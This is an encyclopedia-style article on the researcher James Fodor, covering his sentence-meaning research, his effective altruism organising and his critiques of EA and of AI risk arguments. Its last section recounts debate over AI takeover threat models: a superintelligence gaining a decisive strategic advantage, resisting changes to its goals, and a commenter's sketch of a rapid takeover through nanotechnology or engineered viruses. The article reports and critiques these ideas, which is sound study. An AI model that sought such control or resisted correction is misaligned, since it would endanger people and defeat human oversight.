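# James Fodor: research career, effective altruism work and criticism of AI risk arguments

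## Education, research posts and work on how sentences carry meaning

James Fodor is an Australian researcher in computational neuroscience and linguistics who did his doctoral work at the University of Melbourne. He studies how people combine the meanings of words into the meaning of a sentence, and whether AI language systems do this in a similar way. Many readers know him better for the long arguments he has published since 2018 against treating AI as a threat to human survival, and more recently against the belief that human-level AI is near. Both ideas are influential in effective altruism, a movement in which he has been an organiser for years.

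James Fodor is easily confused with Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), the philosopher of mind, because their subjects overlap. Jerry Fodor held that thoughts have an internal structure much like that of sentences, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains, and James Fodor's papers cite him on this point.

A few terms recur in the debates he takes part in. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most. The EA Forum is its main public discussion site. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work,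 though authors set the threshold differently. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further to answer questions and do tasks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score and compare AI models.

### Education and posts

According to *James Fodor*, an undated staff and student page from the University of Melbourne, Fodor completed graduate studies in physics and economics at Melbourne and a master's degree in neuroscience at the Australian National University. He also worked as a research assistant in structural biology at Monash University. The page lists him as a PhD student at Melbourne's Centre for Brain, Mind and Markets, but gives no years for any of this.

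In *Exploring the Frontiers of Computational Neuroscience*, the interviewer Adam Ford introduced Fodor as a student at the Australian National University as of 2020 who hoped eventually to complete a PhD. By June 2023 Fodor was publishing from a student address at the Melbourne centre, so he began the doctorate between 2020 and mid-2023.

It is less clear whether Fodor has finished his doctorate. He still calls himself a PhD candidate on his podcast's website, as does an author note in the magazine Rationale, *About James Fodor*, but neither page is dated. A paper he revised in May 2026 gives the Melbourne centre as his address. His newest affiliation is on a conference poster from September 2026. *Decomposing the neural correlates of language* (Fodor and Wehbe, 2026) lists him and his co-author Leila Wehbe under Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, where Wehbe is an associate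 professor of machine learning. A move like this often follows a completed doctorate, but there is no public confirmation that Melbourne has awarded the degree. The poster gives no job titles, so his exact position at Carnegie Mellon is uncertain.

These dates help show how much professional expertise Fodor had when he wrote each critique. According to his EA Forum profile, he posted his five-part *Critique of Superintelligence* in December 2018 and his review of the book *The Precipice* in May 2020. He wrote the first, and probably the second, before he began doctoral research. His scientific work at that time was in a different field. The *James Fodor* page on the bibliography site csauthors.net lists a 2020 article in *BMC Bioinformatics* on methods for finding recurring patterns in biological networks. He published his first forum post on the limits of language models on 3 June 2023,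 the same month he presented his first paper on computational models of word meaning. From then on, his research and his criticism covered the same subject, and a 2025 paper on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks is part of both.

### From words to sentences

That first paper, *The Importance of Context in the Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2023), dealt with single words. Language researchers commonly represent a word as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a program derives from the words that appear near it in large amounts of text. Words with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The paper compared a range of embedding models with people's judgements of how similar words are. The embeddings did reasonably well overall but failed on antonyms and on words with several meanings. Fodor and his colleagues traced both failures to missing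 context. The people in these datasets had also judged the words without context, so a model apparently needs information about context even to reproduce judgements that people make without it.

Sentences raise a harder problem, which linguists call compositionality. This is the way the meaning of a phrase or sentence is built from the meanings of its words and their arrangement. "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help" contain the same words, but English speakers easily tell who is asking whom. Linguists appeal to compositionality to explain why people can understand new sentences, and why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John."

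Fodor's main published study, *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (2025), compared three families of computer models to find which comes closest to people in this respect. He wrote it with the Melbourne psychologist Simon De Deyne and Shinsuke Suzuki of Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, and it appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics*.

Vector-based models turn a sentence into one list of numbers, or vector. The simplest version averages the vectors of the words. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. An average ignores word order, so both sentences about the professor and the student get the same vector and a similarity of exactly 1. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current LLMs, also receive information about the position of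 each word and learn during training how to combine words. But nobody programs the rules for doing this, and the result is still a single vector.

Syntax-based models instead use a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to turn a sentence into a graph. The main verb is at the root, and labelled branches show who did what to whom. The graph makes the structure explicit but treats words as bare symbols, so it has no built-in way to represent that "professor" is closer in meaning to "teacher" than to "desert."

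Hybrid models try to have both. Most earlier attempts fed grammatical information into a transformer, and by their own authors' figures they gained two percentage points or less over comparable models without it. Fodor and colleagues built something much simpler. Their main hybrid, VerbNet-CN, first sorts the words of a sentence into eight roles: the verb, the Agent (who acts), the Patient and the Theme (who or what the action affects or concerns), and four for time, manner, location and trajectory. It averages the word vectors within each role, compares the two sentences role by role, and takes a weighted average of the eight similarities:

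SentSim(s₁, s₂) = Σ βᵢ · RoleSim(rᵢ,₁, rᵢ,₂)

Here rᵢ,₁ and rᵢ,₂ are the vectors for role i in the two sentences, and βᵢ is the weight of that role. The verb has a weight of 3, the Agent, Patient and Theme each have a weight of 2, and the remaining four roles each have a weight of 0.5. The first four weights came from a small pilot study, and the others came from the authors' intuition.

In the professor and student example, suppose for illustration that the vectors for "professor" and "student" have a similarity of 0.5, with the person asked as the Patient and the help as the Theme. The verb and the Theme match perfectly, while the Agent and the Patient each match at 0.5. The weighted average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 9, or about 0.78, whereas plain averaging gave 1. The swap lowers the score because the model never mixes the two people into one vector.

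### The test and its results

The study needed new test material because the existing collections of rated sentence pairs were too easy for models that ignore word order. On STSS-131, a set built from dictionary definitions, one such model, plain averaging, correlated with human ratings at 0.871, compared with 0.960 for OpenAI's sentence embeddings. A correlation that high implies that the ratings mostly reflect shared vocabulary.

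Their own dataset, STS3k, has 2,800 pairs of single-clause sentences, without pronouns, proper names or explicit negation. Of these, 1,065 are ordinary pairs. The other 1,735 are adversarial, meaning they were written so that overlap in words does not match similarity in meaning. In 914 of them, two, three or four sentence elements are swapped. The professor and student pair is a double swap. One quadruple swap pairs "The firm paid for the project with the new government" with "The new government projected increased pay for the firm." In another 679 pairs, one sentence gains up to six modifiers, so fewer of the words match but the core event stays the same. The remaining adversarial pairs are small groups of paraphrases and opposites.

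The team recruited 523 native English speakers online and kept the 501 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated 110 pairs on a seven-point scale, which produced about 20 ratings per pair. The team asked them to consider both the individual words and the overall idea. Agreement was high, with a reliability of 0.953 when the team compared one half of the raters with the other.

For each model the authors then calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares how the model and the human raters rank the pairs from least to most similar. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order. These are the results for the main models, none of which had any training on the new dataset:

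| Model | Type | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word average (Mean-CN) | Vector | 0.800 | −0.291 | 0.368 |
| SentBERT | Vector, transformer | 0.866 | 0.145 | 0.580 |
| OpenAI embeddings | Vector, transformer | 0.890 | 0.184 | 0.598 |
| DefSent | Vector, transformer | 0.868 | 0.494 | 0.701 |
| AMR-SMATCH | Syntax | 0.666 | 0.029 | 0.424 |
| S3BERT | Earlier hybrid | 0.865 | 0.122 | 0.571 |
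| AMR-CN | New hybrid | 0.631 | 0.608 | 0.602 |
| VerbNet-CN | New hybrid | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.672 |

The negative figure for word averaging follows from the test's design, because swapped pairs share nearly all their words. Averaging ranks these pairs as most similar, while people rank them below pairs that only gained modifiers. The transformers' low scores are more informative because transformers could in principle have used word order. Human ratings fell steadily as more elements changed, from about 0.6 for one altered element to about 0.4 for four swapped elements, while the similarity scores from SentBERT and OpenAI's embeddings changed comparatively little.

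The authors also tested whether training could fix this. SentBERT scored about 0.8 when trained on a random sample of the whole dataset and tested on the rest, but only about 0.4 when trained on ordinary pairs and tested on adversarial ones. VerbNet-CN scored 0.57 in the second test. The authors interpret this as a failure to generalise, since the transformer can learn the adversarial patterns from examples of them but not from ordinary sentences. They conclude that even leading transformers, unlike people, rely mainly on vocabulary to represent a sentence, and that models of human meaning should include explicit structure.

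The paper presents the new hybrids as the best models on STS3k. This finding is solid for the adversarial pairs but does not hold over the full dataset, where the transformer DefSent comes out ahead, at 0.701 against 0.672. On ordinary pairs, every transformer in the table beats both new hybrids by a wide margin. DefSent learned from dictionary definitions, and the authors can only speculate about why that helped. They also corrected the automatic parses for VerbNet-CN by hand, an advantage that no transformer had. This does not seem to have been decisive, since the other hybrid, AMR-CN, used an automatic parser and still reached 0.608 on the adversarial pairs.

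The paper tested embeddings, which summarize a sentence in one vector, and this limits the conclusions it supports about AI in general. A poor summary does not establish that a chatbot would mistake who asked whom for help, and Fodor and his co-authors used GPT-4 to label the roles in every sentence as a check on their parser. They write that the results do not make transformers useless as language models, that their hybrids handle only simple sentences and are no replacement for transformers, and that it is unclear whether much more training data would remove the weakness. The models are also old by now. SentBERT dates from 2019, and the journal accepted the paper in August 2024.

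### Looking for the same pattern in the brain

Ratings measure only indirectly how people represent a sentence, so the next study measured brain activity. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) used high-field fMRI to scan 30 people while each read 108 sentences four times. The sentences were divided into six families, each built from one set of words, so that 918 pairs shared most of their vocabulary and differed mainly in structure.

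The researchers used representational similarity analysis. For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a given model's two representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Over all 5,778 pairs, the models differed little, since vocabulary alone separates most of the sentences. Within the families, in the brain's language network, word averaging correlated with brain activity at −0.204, the transformers at −0.045 on average, a syntax-based model at 0.047 and VerbNet-CN at 0.070. The order of word averaging, transformers and the hybrid model matched the team's preregistered predictions.

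Even the best of these correlations is very small, as is common with noisy scans of individual people, but the gap between VerbNet-CN and the transformers is statistically clear. People's similarity ratings for these sentences had close to zero correlation with the brain data, below the hybrid and only slightly above the transformers. The authors call this surprising. It weakens the link between the two studies, because the earlier one used such ratings as the standard for how humans represent meaning.

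In its published assessment, the journal *eLife* called the finding valuable and the evidence solid, but noted that the sentences were highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough. One reviewer of *When word order matters* welcomed it as a bold challenge to research that stresses similarities between transformers and human thought. Another objected to averaging the embeddings of several transformers, because this might blur what each had learned. The revised version from May 2026 instead describes calculating a correlation for each of five transformers and averaging the correlations.

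Fodor's poster with Wehbe partly explains why earlier studies found that LLMs predict brain activity well. They reanalysed brain recordings from three people who had each listened to 80 autobiographical stories, about twenty hours of audio. Individual words and their senses accounted for about 60% of the brain activity that language features could explain, syntax and semantic roles for 30%, and the wider story for 10%. With natural speech, a model can therefore predict a good deal from vocabulary alone, and its weakness on structure would barely affect the results. Three listeners is a small sample, though each supplied an unusual amount of data.

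*Using computational semantics to study meaning in the brain* (Fodor and Suzuki, 2026) reviews the wider field for the journal *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews*. It starts from two research traditions that study the same questions separately. Neuroscientists look for patterns of activity across the cortex that correspond to meaning, while computational linguists build artificial networks that also represent meaning as patterns of activity. Growing awareness of this parallel and rapid progress in LLMs have led to a surge of work combining the two. According to the research digest NeuroBriefs (2026), the review concludes that vector models give neuroscience better tools, particularly for natural language, but that the field needs cleaner methods and stronger comparisons between models. This fits Fodor's own experiments, which hold vocabulary nearly constant because a model may predict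 brain activity for uninteresting reasons.

### Podcast and blog

Fodor has explained science to the public for longer than he has published research. He started *The Science of Everything Podcast* in 2010 and was still adding episodes in 2026, when there were 167. He researches, records and edits it alone. EnterpriseAM's *Everything you need to know about everything* describes the episodes as lectures of about an hour, without sound effects, on subjects from genetics and nutrition to space and popular culture.

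His blog, *The Godless Theist*, covers philosophy, history and religion, and includes some of his writing on effective altruism. In June 2019 he shared an essay from the blog on the EA Forum, arguing that the movement is an ideology and not just a question about how to do good. He has also been involved in sceptical and atheist activism.

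## Organising and criticising within the effective altruism community

On his EA Forum profile, Fodor calls himself an "EA organiser from Melbourne." His oldest post there, from 15 October 2014, announces an Effective Altruism Melbourne meetup with a screening and discussion on whether foreign aid works. He was therefore active in the movement at least four years before he first criticised its views on AI on the forum. It is unclear from the post whether he led the group.

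In July 2019, Fodor posted a literature review on how to run local EA groups. He explained in a comment that he had deliberately left out advice and included only information backed by specific empirical evidence. Another user, David Nash, worried that this approach gives too much weight to whatever is easiest to measure and could lead groups to pursue the wrong activities. A similar disagreement arose five years later over Fodor's survey of conference attendees.

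Fodor has worked on EAGx conferences, regional events that local organisers run with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). On 30 September 2020 he announced that applications were open for EAGxAsia-Pacific 2020, but his exact role is unclear from the announcement. He sat on the organising committee for EAGxAustralia 2023 and co-wrote the event's public report.

Fodor and Sarre report in *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023* that the conference took place at the University of Melbourne from 22 to 24 September 2023. The organisers accepted 317 of 361 applicants, and 279 people attended, including 56 invited speakers. On average, attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.63 out of 10 and reported 7.31 new connections. The net cost was about 200,000 Australian dollars, or 63 US dollars per connection, compared with an average of 152 US dollars for EAGx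 conferences in 2022.

In September 2021 Fodor objected to the COVID protocol for a London EA conference, arguing that it should follow World Health Organization guidelines. The organisers revised it to say that they would encourage masks. Fodor welcomed the change but still thought masks should be compulsory.

### The ideology essay

Fodor's first widely read criticism of the movement was *Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question* (2019), a reply to a well-known forum post by Helen Toner. Toner argued that movements such as feminism and libertarianism each answer a question, for example how big a role government should play in people's lives. Effective altruism, in her view, only asks how to do the most good with the resources one has.

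Fodor agrees that EA asks this question but thinks it can still be an ideology, which he defines as "a constellation of beliefs and perspectives" that shapes how its adherents see the world. Adherents of an ideology favour certain questions and methods of answering them, so they tend to dismiss some answers without much investigation.

Fodor argues that Toner's question, how to do the most good, is itself a choice. A virtue ethicist might instead ask what a virtuous person would do for people in absolute poverty, and a Marxist might ask which oppressive systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them. In his view, Toner's question assumes that one can compare the value of very different causes, and that historical ties between helper and helped are not of critical moral importance. Fodor also writes that EA organisations rely almost exclusively on experiments, mathematical models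 and abstract philosophy, and neglect ethnography, sociological theory, historical case studies and even regression analysis, the standard statistical technique for estimating how one quantity varies with others.

As Fodor summarises it, the usual EA case for working on AI safety is that many experts take the danger seriously, the harm could be enormous, and few people work on preventing it. He then builds arguments of the same form for overthrowing global capitalism, investigating which religion is true, and responding to resource depletion. For religion, he notes that some intelligent and educated philosophers are believers, many religions threaten unbelievers with very long or eternal suffering, and systematic study of the competing claims receives very little time or money.

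Fodor does not claim that these are good causes. His point is that the standard argument fails to single out AI safety, and that EAs had not noticed because they were already more interested in new technologies. When he searched the forum for "resource depletion" he found nothing, and "socialism" turned up two articles. He ends up attributing five assumptions to the movement:

- Only the natural world matters when deciding how to act.
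- Ethics is about maximising good outcomes.
- Rational thinking follows Bayesian probability, game theory and decision theory.
- The best way to study a problem is to model it abstractly and then, if possible, test the model.
- New technology drives long-term change more than political reform does.

Several commenters disputed the definition. One pointed out that climate science also favours certain questions, methods and answers, so it would count as an ideology too. This commenter would reserve the word for movements that take empirical claims for granted and mix them with moral ones. Others read Toner's slogan as an aspiration, so a description of the movement's current habits cannot refute it. Fodor's definition is broad, but he uses it openly and says that having an ideology is not a fault, and in a later comment he called it a good thing.

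Commenters were more critical of his claims about methods. They pointed out that development economics, which has shaped EA thinking on global health, uses regressions constantly, and that GiveWell's recommendation of deworming charities depends largely on them. The funder Open Philanthropy had also commissioned or written more than ten historical case studies. These commenters agreed that ethnography was rare.

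Some commenters also tried to show why AI safety is different. One estimated that each of Fodor's three alternatives already receives over $10 billion of effort a year, compared with tens of millions for AI safety. Fodor had anticipated this objection. He wrote that companies spend billions on AI in general but EAs count only the small part that concerns safety, and he wanted them to likewise count only serious research on the other causes. The estimate for religion included the hours individuals spend looking for a true faith, so it does not really answer his point. Another reply was that a safe superintelligence could solve all the other problems, but this would set AI apart only for readers who already accept that such a system is achievable, which Fodor had disputed the year before.

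A former executive director of the Foundational Research Institute who had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute wished it were possible to "triple-upvote" Fodor's essay, even though it criticised both organisations. Fodor made the same case in *Is EA an Ideology?* (2023), an episode of the podcast Critiques of EA. In a more recent comment, he wrote that the movement still has surprisingly little diversity of thought about AI safety.

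### Governance after FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and other senior staff were effective altruists. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, supported many EA organisations, but this support stopped abruptly when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. An editor's note in Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) predicted that the collapse might seriously damage the movement's future funding.

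Some forum users called FTX's collapse a "black swan" that nobody could have foreseen. Fodor disagreed in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA*, posted on 14 November 2022. He wrote as a concerned member without inside knowledge, and listed six cases of weak governance in EA or organisations close to it. The oldest was the theft of more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, in 2009. The list also included poor records and weak board oversight at CEA from 2016 to 2019, inadequate financial records at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2018, and loose rules on conflicts of interest at FTX and the Future Fund.

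Fodor traced these failures to a common culture. Young idealists with similar backgrounds and little career experience founded many of the organisations, and they copied start-ups by moving fast and relying on personal trust. Few of them found accounting or board structure interesting. He asked EAs to be clear about who answers to whom, declare conflicts of interest, record how they reach decisions and protect people who complain about those in power. He thought these rules should tighten as an organisation gains money and influence, but did not want every local group to become a bureaucracy.

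The most direct objection was that FTX was not an EA organisation and most of its employees were not EAs, so better norms in the movement would probably not have changed how the company operated. Another commenter noted that the thief in 2009 was a financial officer, the kind of person an organisation hires to provide oversight. Someone who ran an EA organisation defended these groups, writing that before about 2019 they had little money and few experienced managers, and that ordinary non-profits are often no better governed.

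An anonymous forum post, *To what extent & how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* (2024), identifies fraud as the crucial issue in the FTX affair, rather than risky bets or bad financial management. By then a court had sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. This counts against treating FTX as the same kind of failure as poor bookkeeping at a charity. Fodor also acknowledged that he had no data on whether EA has more of these problems than similar movements, which a list of failures cannot show.

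His case is stronger as a warning about the movement's own institutions, and one commenter added examples he had missed. The charity Effective Ventures had a five-person board responsible for ten organisations, including CEA and 80,000 Hours. Two people who left GiveWell's board in 2019 had publicly criticised changes to it, and one of them said the leadership did not take the board's role seriously enough.

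### The survey of conference attendees

Fodor also applied his demand for accountability to his own conference. CEA judges EAGx events mainly by asking attendees afterwards what they gained, with cost per new connection as a key measure. Because people who enjoyed a conference may overstate its benefits, Fodor and Tidmarsh, another member of the 2023 committee, tried a different method. They published the results in July 2024 as *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes after six months*.

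They asked attendees about their current attitudes and past behaviour shortly before the conference and again six months later, without asking what the conference had done for them. A control group of people who had some contact with EA but did not attend answered the same questions. The organisers recruited this group through their mailing list, Facebook groups and personal invitations, and also approached people who had won a place but not come. The effect of the conference is then the difference between two changes:

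effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (control after − control before)

Fodor and Tidmarsh followed both groups forward in time, so despite its title, this is not a case-control study in the usual medical sense. In those studies, researchers start with people who do or do not have some outcome and look back for causes.

Seventy-eight people, 38 attendees and 40 controls, completed both rounds. About 42% of each group dropped out between the rounds. The final sample covered about 14% of attendees and about 3% of the people contacted for the control group. Participants received a sticker and could direct a donation of 50 Australian dollars to an effective charity.

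The survey had 21 questions. Four asked how many EA events respondents had attended in the past six months, how many people in the movement they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated and how important EA principles were in their lives. Eight asked how much priority they gave to causes such as global poverty and AI risk, and another eight asked when they had last done things like volunteering or applying for an EA job. The remaining question asked how they planned to improve the world, and the written answers showed no consistent pattern.

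The groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to more events than the control group (5.7 against 3.1) and had more EA friends (12.9 against 4.9), but had donated less (A$839 against A$2,430). The authors suspect that the control group contained more established professionals and fewer students, though they had not asked about age.

Six months later almost nothing had changed in either group. The only significant result was for donations, which rose by $43 among attendees and fell by $1,263 in the control group, a difference of $1,306 (p = 0.004). Fodor and Tidmarsh consider this spurious because many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June, and only the first survey's six-month period included June. Without the donors who seemed to follow this pattern, the difference shrank to $341 and was no longer significant (p = 0.09). They conclude that they can rule out effects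 larger than about 20% on most measures.

The main objection was that the sample was too small. One commenter calculated that with groups of 38 and 40 people, the survey had only a 22.8% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points on its rating scales. About 200 people per group would have raised this to 80%. An average change of 0.2 points could mean that a fifth of respondents moved up a whole step, for example from doing something monthly to doing it weekly, so the survey could easily have missed a change that matters.

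The authors had argued that the survey was sensitive enough because it detected the initial differences between the groups. But those differences were large, so detecting them does not show that the survey could detect a much smaller change over time. Fodor largely conceded this in his reply, saying that the design would need a larger sample to find effects below roughly 15 to 20%.

One commenter thought the groups were too different to compare. An author replied that the method allows different starting levels, as long as both groups would have followed similar trends without the conference. A harder problem is that many attendees were already deeply involved and may have attended earlier conferences. If the conferences keep these people from becoming less involved, their answers would stay the same even though the events were working. The author answered that engagement should still be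 higher in the six months after a conference than in the six months before it, but this holds only if the benefit fades within a year.

CEA's events team welcomed the study and called it a data point against a benefit the team often claims for its events. The team did not expect to change its approach, because it thought most of the value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator. The authors had raised this possibility. If one attendee in ten benefits greatly, a sample of 38 would contain about four such people.

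The survey is good evidence against a large, lasting effect on the typical attendee who responded, but weak evidence about smaller or rarer effects. Six months later, attendees reported no clear increase in the number of people they could ask for a favour, which casts some doubt on the figure of 7.31 new connections per person. Fodor and Tidmarsh recommended a randomised trial at a larger conference, which would give places to half of about sixty borderline applicants.

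### Which posts drew attention

Readers' votes give each forum post a score called karma. These are the scores and comment counts for some of Fodor's posts on 16 June 2026:

| Post | Date | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance after FTX | November 2022 | 453 | 55 |
| Survey of EAGx attendees | July 2024 | 228 | 48 |
| Ideology essay | June 2019 | 178 | 46 |
| Scepticism about AGI by 2030 | May 2025 | 134 | 16 |
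| Review of *The Precipice* | May 2020 | 111 | 32 |
| Critique of AI takeover scenarios | August 2022 | 53 | 4 |
| Review of research on local groups | July 2019 | 42 | 8 |
| *Critique of Superintelligence* (five posts) | December 2018 | 3 to 22 each | 34 in total |

His three highest-scoring posts are about the movement. Karma measures interest only roughly and agreement poorly, because some votes count for more than others and scores have tended to rise over the years. The governance post also appeared within days of the FTX collapse, when the subject dominated the forum. One critic of the ideology essay complained that EAs are too enthusiastic about anyone who criticises them and judge such posts too leniently.

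Fodor's 2018 posts on superintelligence did not receive the same leniency. Their format may have hurt their reception. The user Aaron Gertler suggested at the time that Fodor could have fitted the material into fewer than five posts. The posts still started a substantive discussion, and Fodor answered objections about self-improving AI, common sense and whether an AI would resist changes to its goals.

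## Criticism of the existential risk argument, 2018 to 2022

On 13 December 2018, before he began his doctorate, Fodor posted his first published criticism of AI risk arguments, a five-part series on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The only reason he gives for choosing the book, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, is that it closely resembles the usual case within effective altruism for focusing on AI. He discussed only the book's arguments, not Bostrom's other writing.

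Fodor found the book vague about its conclusion, so he reconstructed its main argument as seven premises:

1. People will probably build a superintelligence within decades or centuries.
2. Some superintelligence will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased.
3. It would probably then capture most of the cosmic endowment, which is all the space and resources in the accessible universe.
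4. It would probably use these resources in ways that conflict with human values.
5. There is a real chance that AI safety work would make this outcome noticeably less likely.
6. If so, that work has an exceptionally high expected value, which is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability.
7. Effective altruists should direct much of their additional money and talent to the cause with the highest expected value.

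The conclusion is that much of this money and talent should go to AI safety. Fodor added premises 6 and 7 himself, because the book hardly discusses them but the movement relies on them. In 2018 he broadly accepted premise 1, agreeing that superhuman AI was quite likely to arrive eventually, even if it took a century.

### Three meanings of intelligence

Fodor's central objection is that Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" in three different ways: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity similar to IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A sound argument has to use one meaning throughout, and Fodor thinks that none of the three makes every step of Bostrom's argument likely.

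One such step concerns what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, which include hacking, social manipulation and technology research. An AI that could do everything a human mind can do would plausibly acquire them all. An AI that was only good at planning might not even be able to use language well. But when Bostrom argues that an AI could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips, Fodor thinks he must have the narrow planner in mind. This table gives Fodor's verdict on each step:

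| Meaning of intelligence | Very fast growth in intelligence | All the superpowers | Absurd goals | No change to its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human cognitive tasks | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| A single quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Fodor admits that these judgements are vague and subjective. The superpowers are likely only if intelligence is defined broadly, as covering all human cognitive tasks. A defender of Bostrom would therefore have to show that an AI with this kind of intelligence could also improve very quickly and still have dangerous goals, and commenters tried to show both.

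### Can several skills grow together?

Bostrom's case for very fast growth starts from the fact that building AI is itself a cognitive task. An AI that surpassed humans at cognitive tasks would be better at building AI, and could use this ability to improve itself. If I is its intelligence and the rate of improvement is proportional to I, then

dI/dt = kI, which gives I(t) = I₀eᵏᵗ

where k is a constant and I₀ is the starting level. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Fodor replies that the equation needs a single quantity I, whereas the claim that AI-building is a cognitive task relies on the broad meaning of intelligence. If the broad kind is a bundle of separate skills, there is no one number to put into the equation.

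A commenter answered that separate skills could reinforce each other and produce the same runaway growth. An invented example illustrates this. Suppose x is an AI's skill at designing algorithms, y is its skill at designing chips, and each skill speeds up the other:

x′ = 0.5y and y′ = 0.2x

Here x′ and y′ are the yearly rates of improvement. If both skills grow exponentially at the same rate r, then r² = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so r is about 0.32. Both skills eventually grow at about this rate from any positive starting levels, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. If both start at 1, x is about 30 and y is about 19 after ten years.

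If chip design does not improve, perhaps because it depends on slow physical tests, y stays at 1. Then x gains only 0.5 a year and reaches 6 after ten years. Its growth is linear instead of exponential, and even that growth may be of little use if a better AI needs both skills.

Fodor accepted that skills might reinforce each other, but said that Bostrom had not argued for this and that dozens of skills could just as easily hold each other back. This criticism is fair, because Bostrom's book needs some reason to expect reinforcement. But it does not justify the "highly unlikely" in Fodor's table, because he gives no evidence that a necessary skill would stop improving.

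Another commenter argued that an AI better than humans at every cognitive task would also be better at improving any given ability. Fodor replied that being good at something and being good at improving it can be unrelated. Designing a better chess program, for example, may not require being good at chess. He conceded that the example was probably poor, and it misses the main point because runaway growth requires only the skills used to build AI to feed back on themselves, not every skill.

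Aaron Gertler suggested that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability. Fodor doubted this because he thought both human intelligence and past progress in AI consisted of many specialised functions. His point about AI is much less convincing now, because large language models have since improved at many different tasks at once through the same general training methods.

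### Able minds with terrible goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Fodor finds this plausible for an AI that only predicts and plans. But the full range of human abilities includes thinking about moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and examining one's own desires. He considers it "extraordinarily unlikely" that an agent good at all of these would remain convinced that it should fill the universe with paperclips.

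Gertler replied that many people in history have had a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skills, yet wanted terrible things. He added that the paperclips stand for alien goals in general, most of which would be less ridiculous. Another commenter cited high-functioning sociopaths, who can be very capable but lack ordinary inhibitions.

Fodor answered that a reflective AI might well end up with goals opposed to human values, and that he denied only that it would be satisfied with extremely narrow ones. This concedes most of what Bostrom needs, because the goals in Premise 4 must conflict with human values but need not be absurd. In the last post of the series, Fodor describes the most dangerous AI as a broadly intelligent one that develops the motives of a psychopath after some time in the world.

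In the third post, he made the related argument that an AI with all human abilities would have the common sense not to take its instructions in a disastrously literal way. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a program can have common sense and still choose its actions by maximising some function, without applying that common sense to the function itself. Shah compared this to human evolution. If people learned that someone had set up evolution to produce creatures that reproduce as much as possible, they would understand the purpose but keep using birth control. Shah did expect advanced AI to interpret its goals sensibly, but only because people would work to make this happen.

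### The rest of the series

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against a takeoff from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within hours or days. Fodor calls Bostrom's arguments for such a takeoff circular because they assume rapid progress at some crucial point, and he adds that experiments, factories and legal permits take time. In the third post, he questions whether a superintelligence would want to spread through the universe, or could if alien civilisations were in the way. He also argues that an AI could revise its goals, as people do when they change religion. In the fourth, he doubts that anyone can make an AI safe before knowing how to build it. In the fifth, he compares the expected value argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can justify almost any demand. He concludes that AI safety deserves more attention from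 society but gets too much within effective altruism.

In the comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, the user Denkenberger defended the idea that an AI could take over very fast. He imagined an AI that orders a little protein by post and uses it to start self-replicating nanotechnology, which extracts uranium from the sea and builds a million nuclear missiles within hours or days. Another commenter pointed out that seawater contains very little uranium. By that commenter's figures for concentration and bomb size, a million bombs would require roughly half the water in the Mediterranean. Denkenberger then suggested that the AI could use engineered viruses instead.

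Fodor's practical points weigh heavily against a takeover within days but much less against one that takes several years, and premise 2 sets no time limit.

A commenter on the fourth post agreed that society has a poor record of making technologies safe in advance, but thought this was because people seldom try. The commenter added that early safety research could reduce the danger without guaranteeing safety. A commenter also linked to research on alien civilisations suggesting that humanity may well be alone. Fodor returned to that subject in a December 2020 post, *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*.

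### The review of The Precipice

In 2018 Fodor had declined to put numbers on his doubts, and he questioned whether a single probability can describe a belief about something as uncertain as future AI. In *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020), he responded to a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, including one in ten from AI with goals that conflict with ours and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. This time Fodor gave his own estimates for both risks to show where he disagreed, but warned readers not to take the exact figures very seriously. He also complained that Ord had not explained how he reached his numbers.

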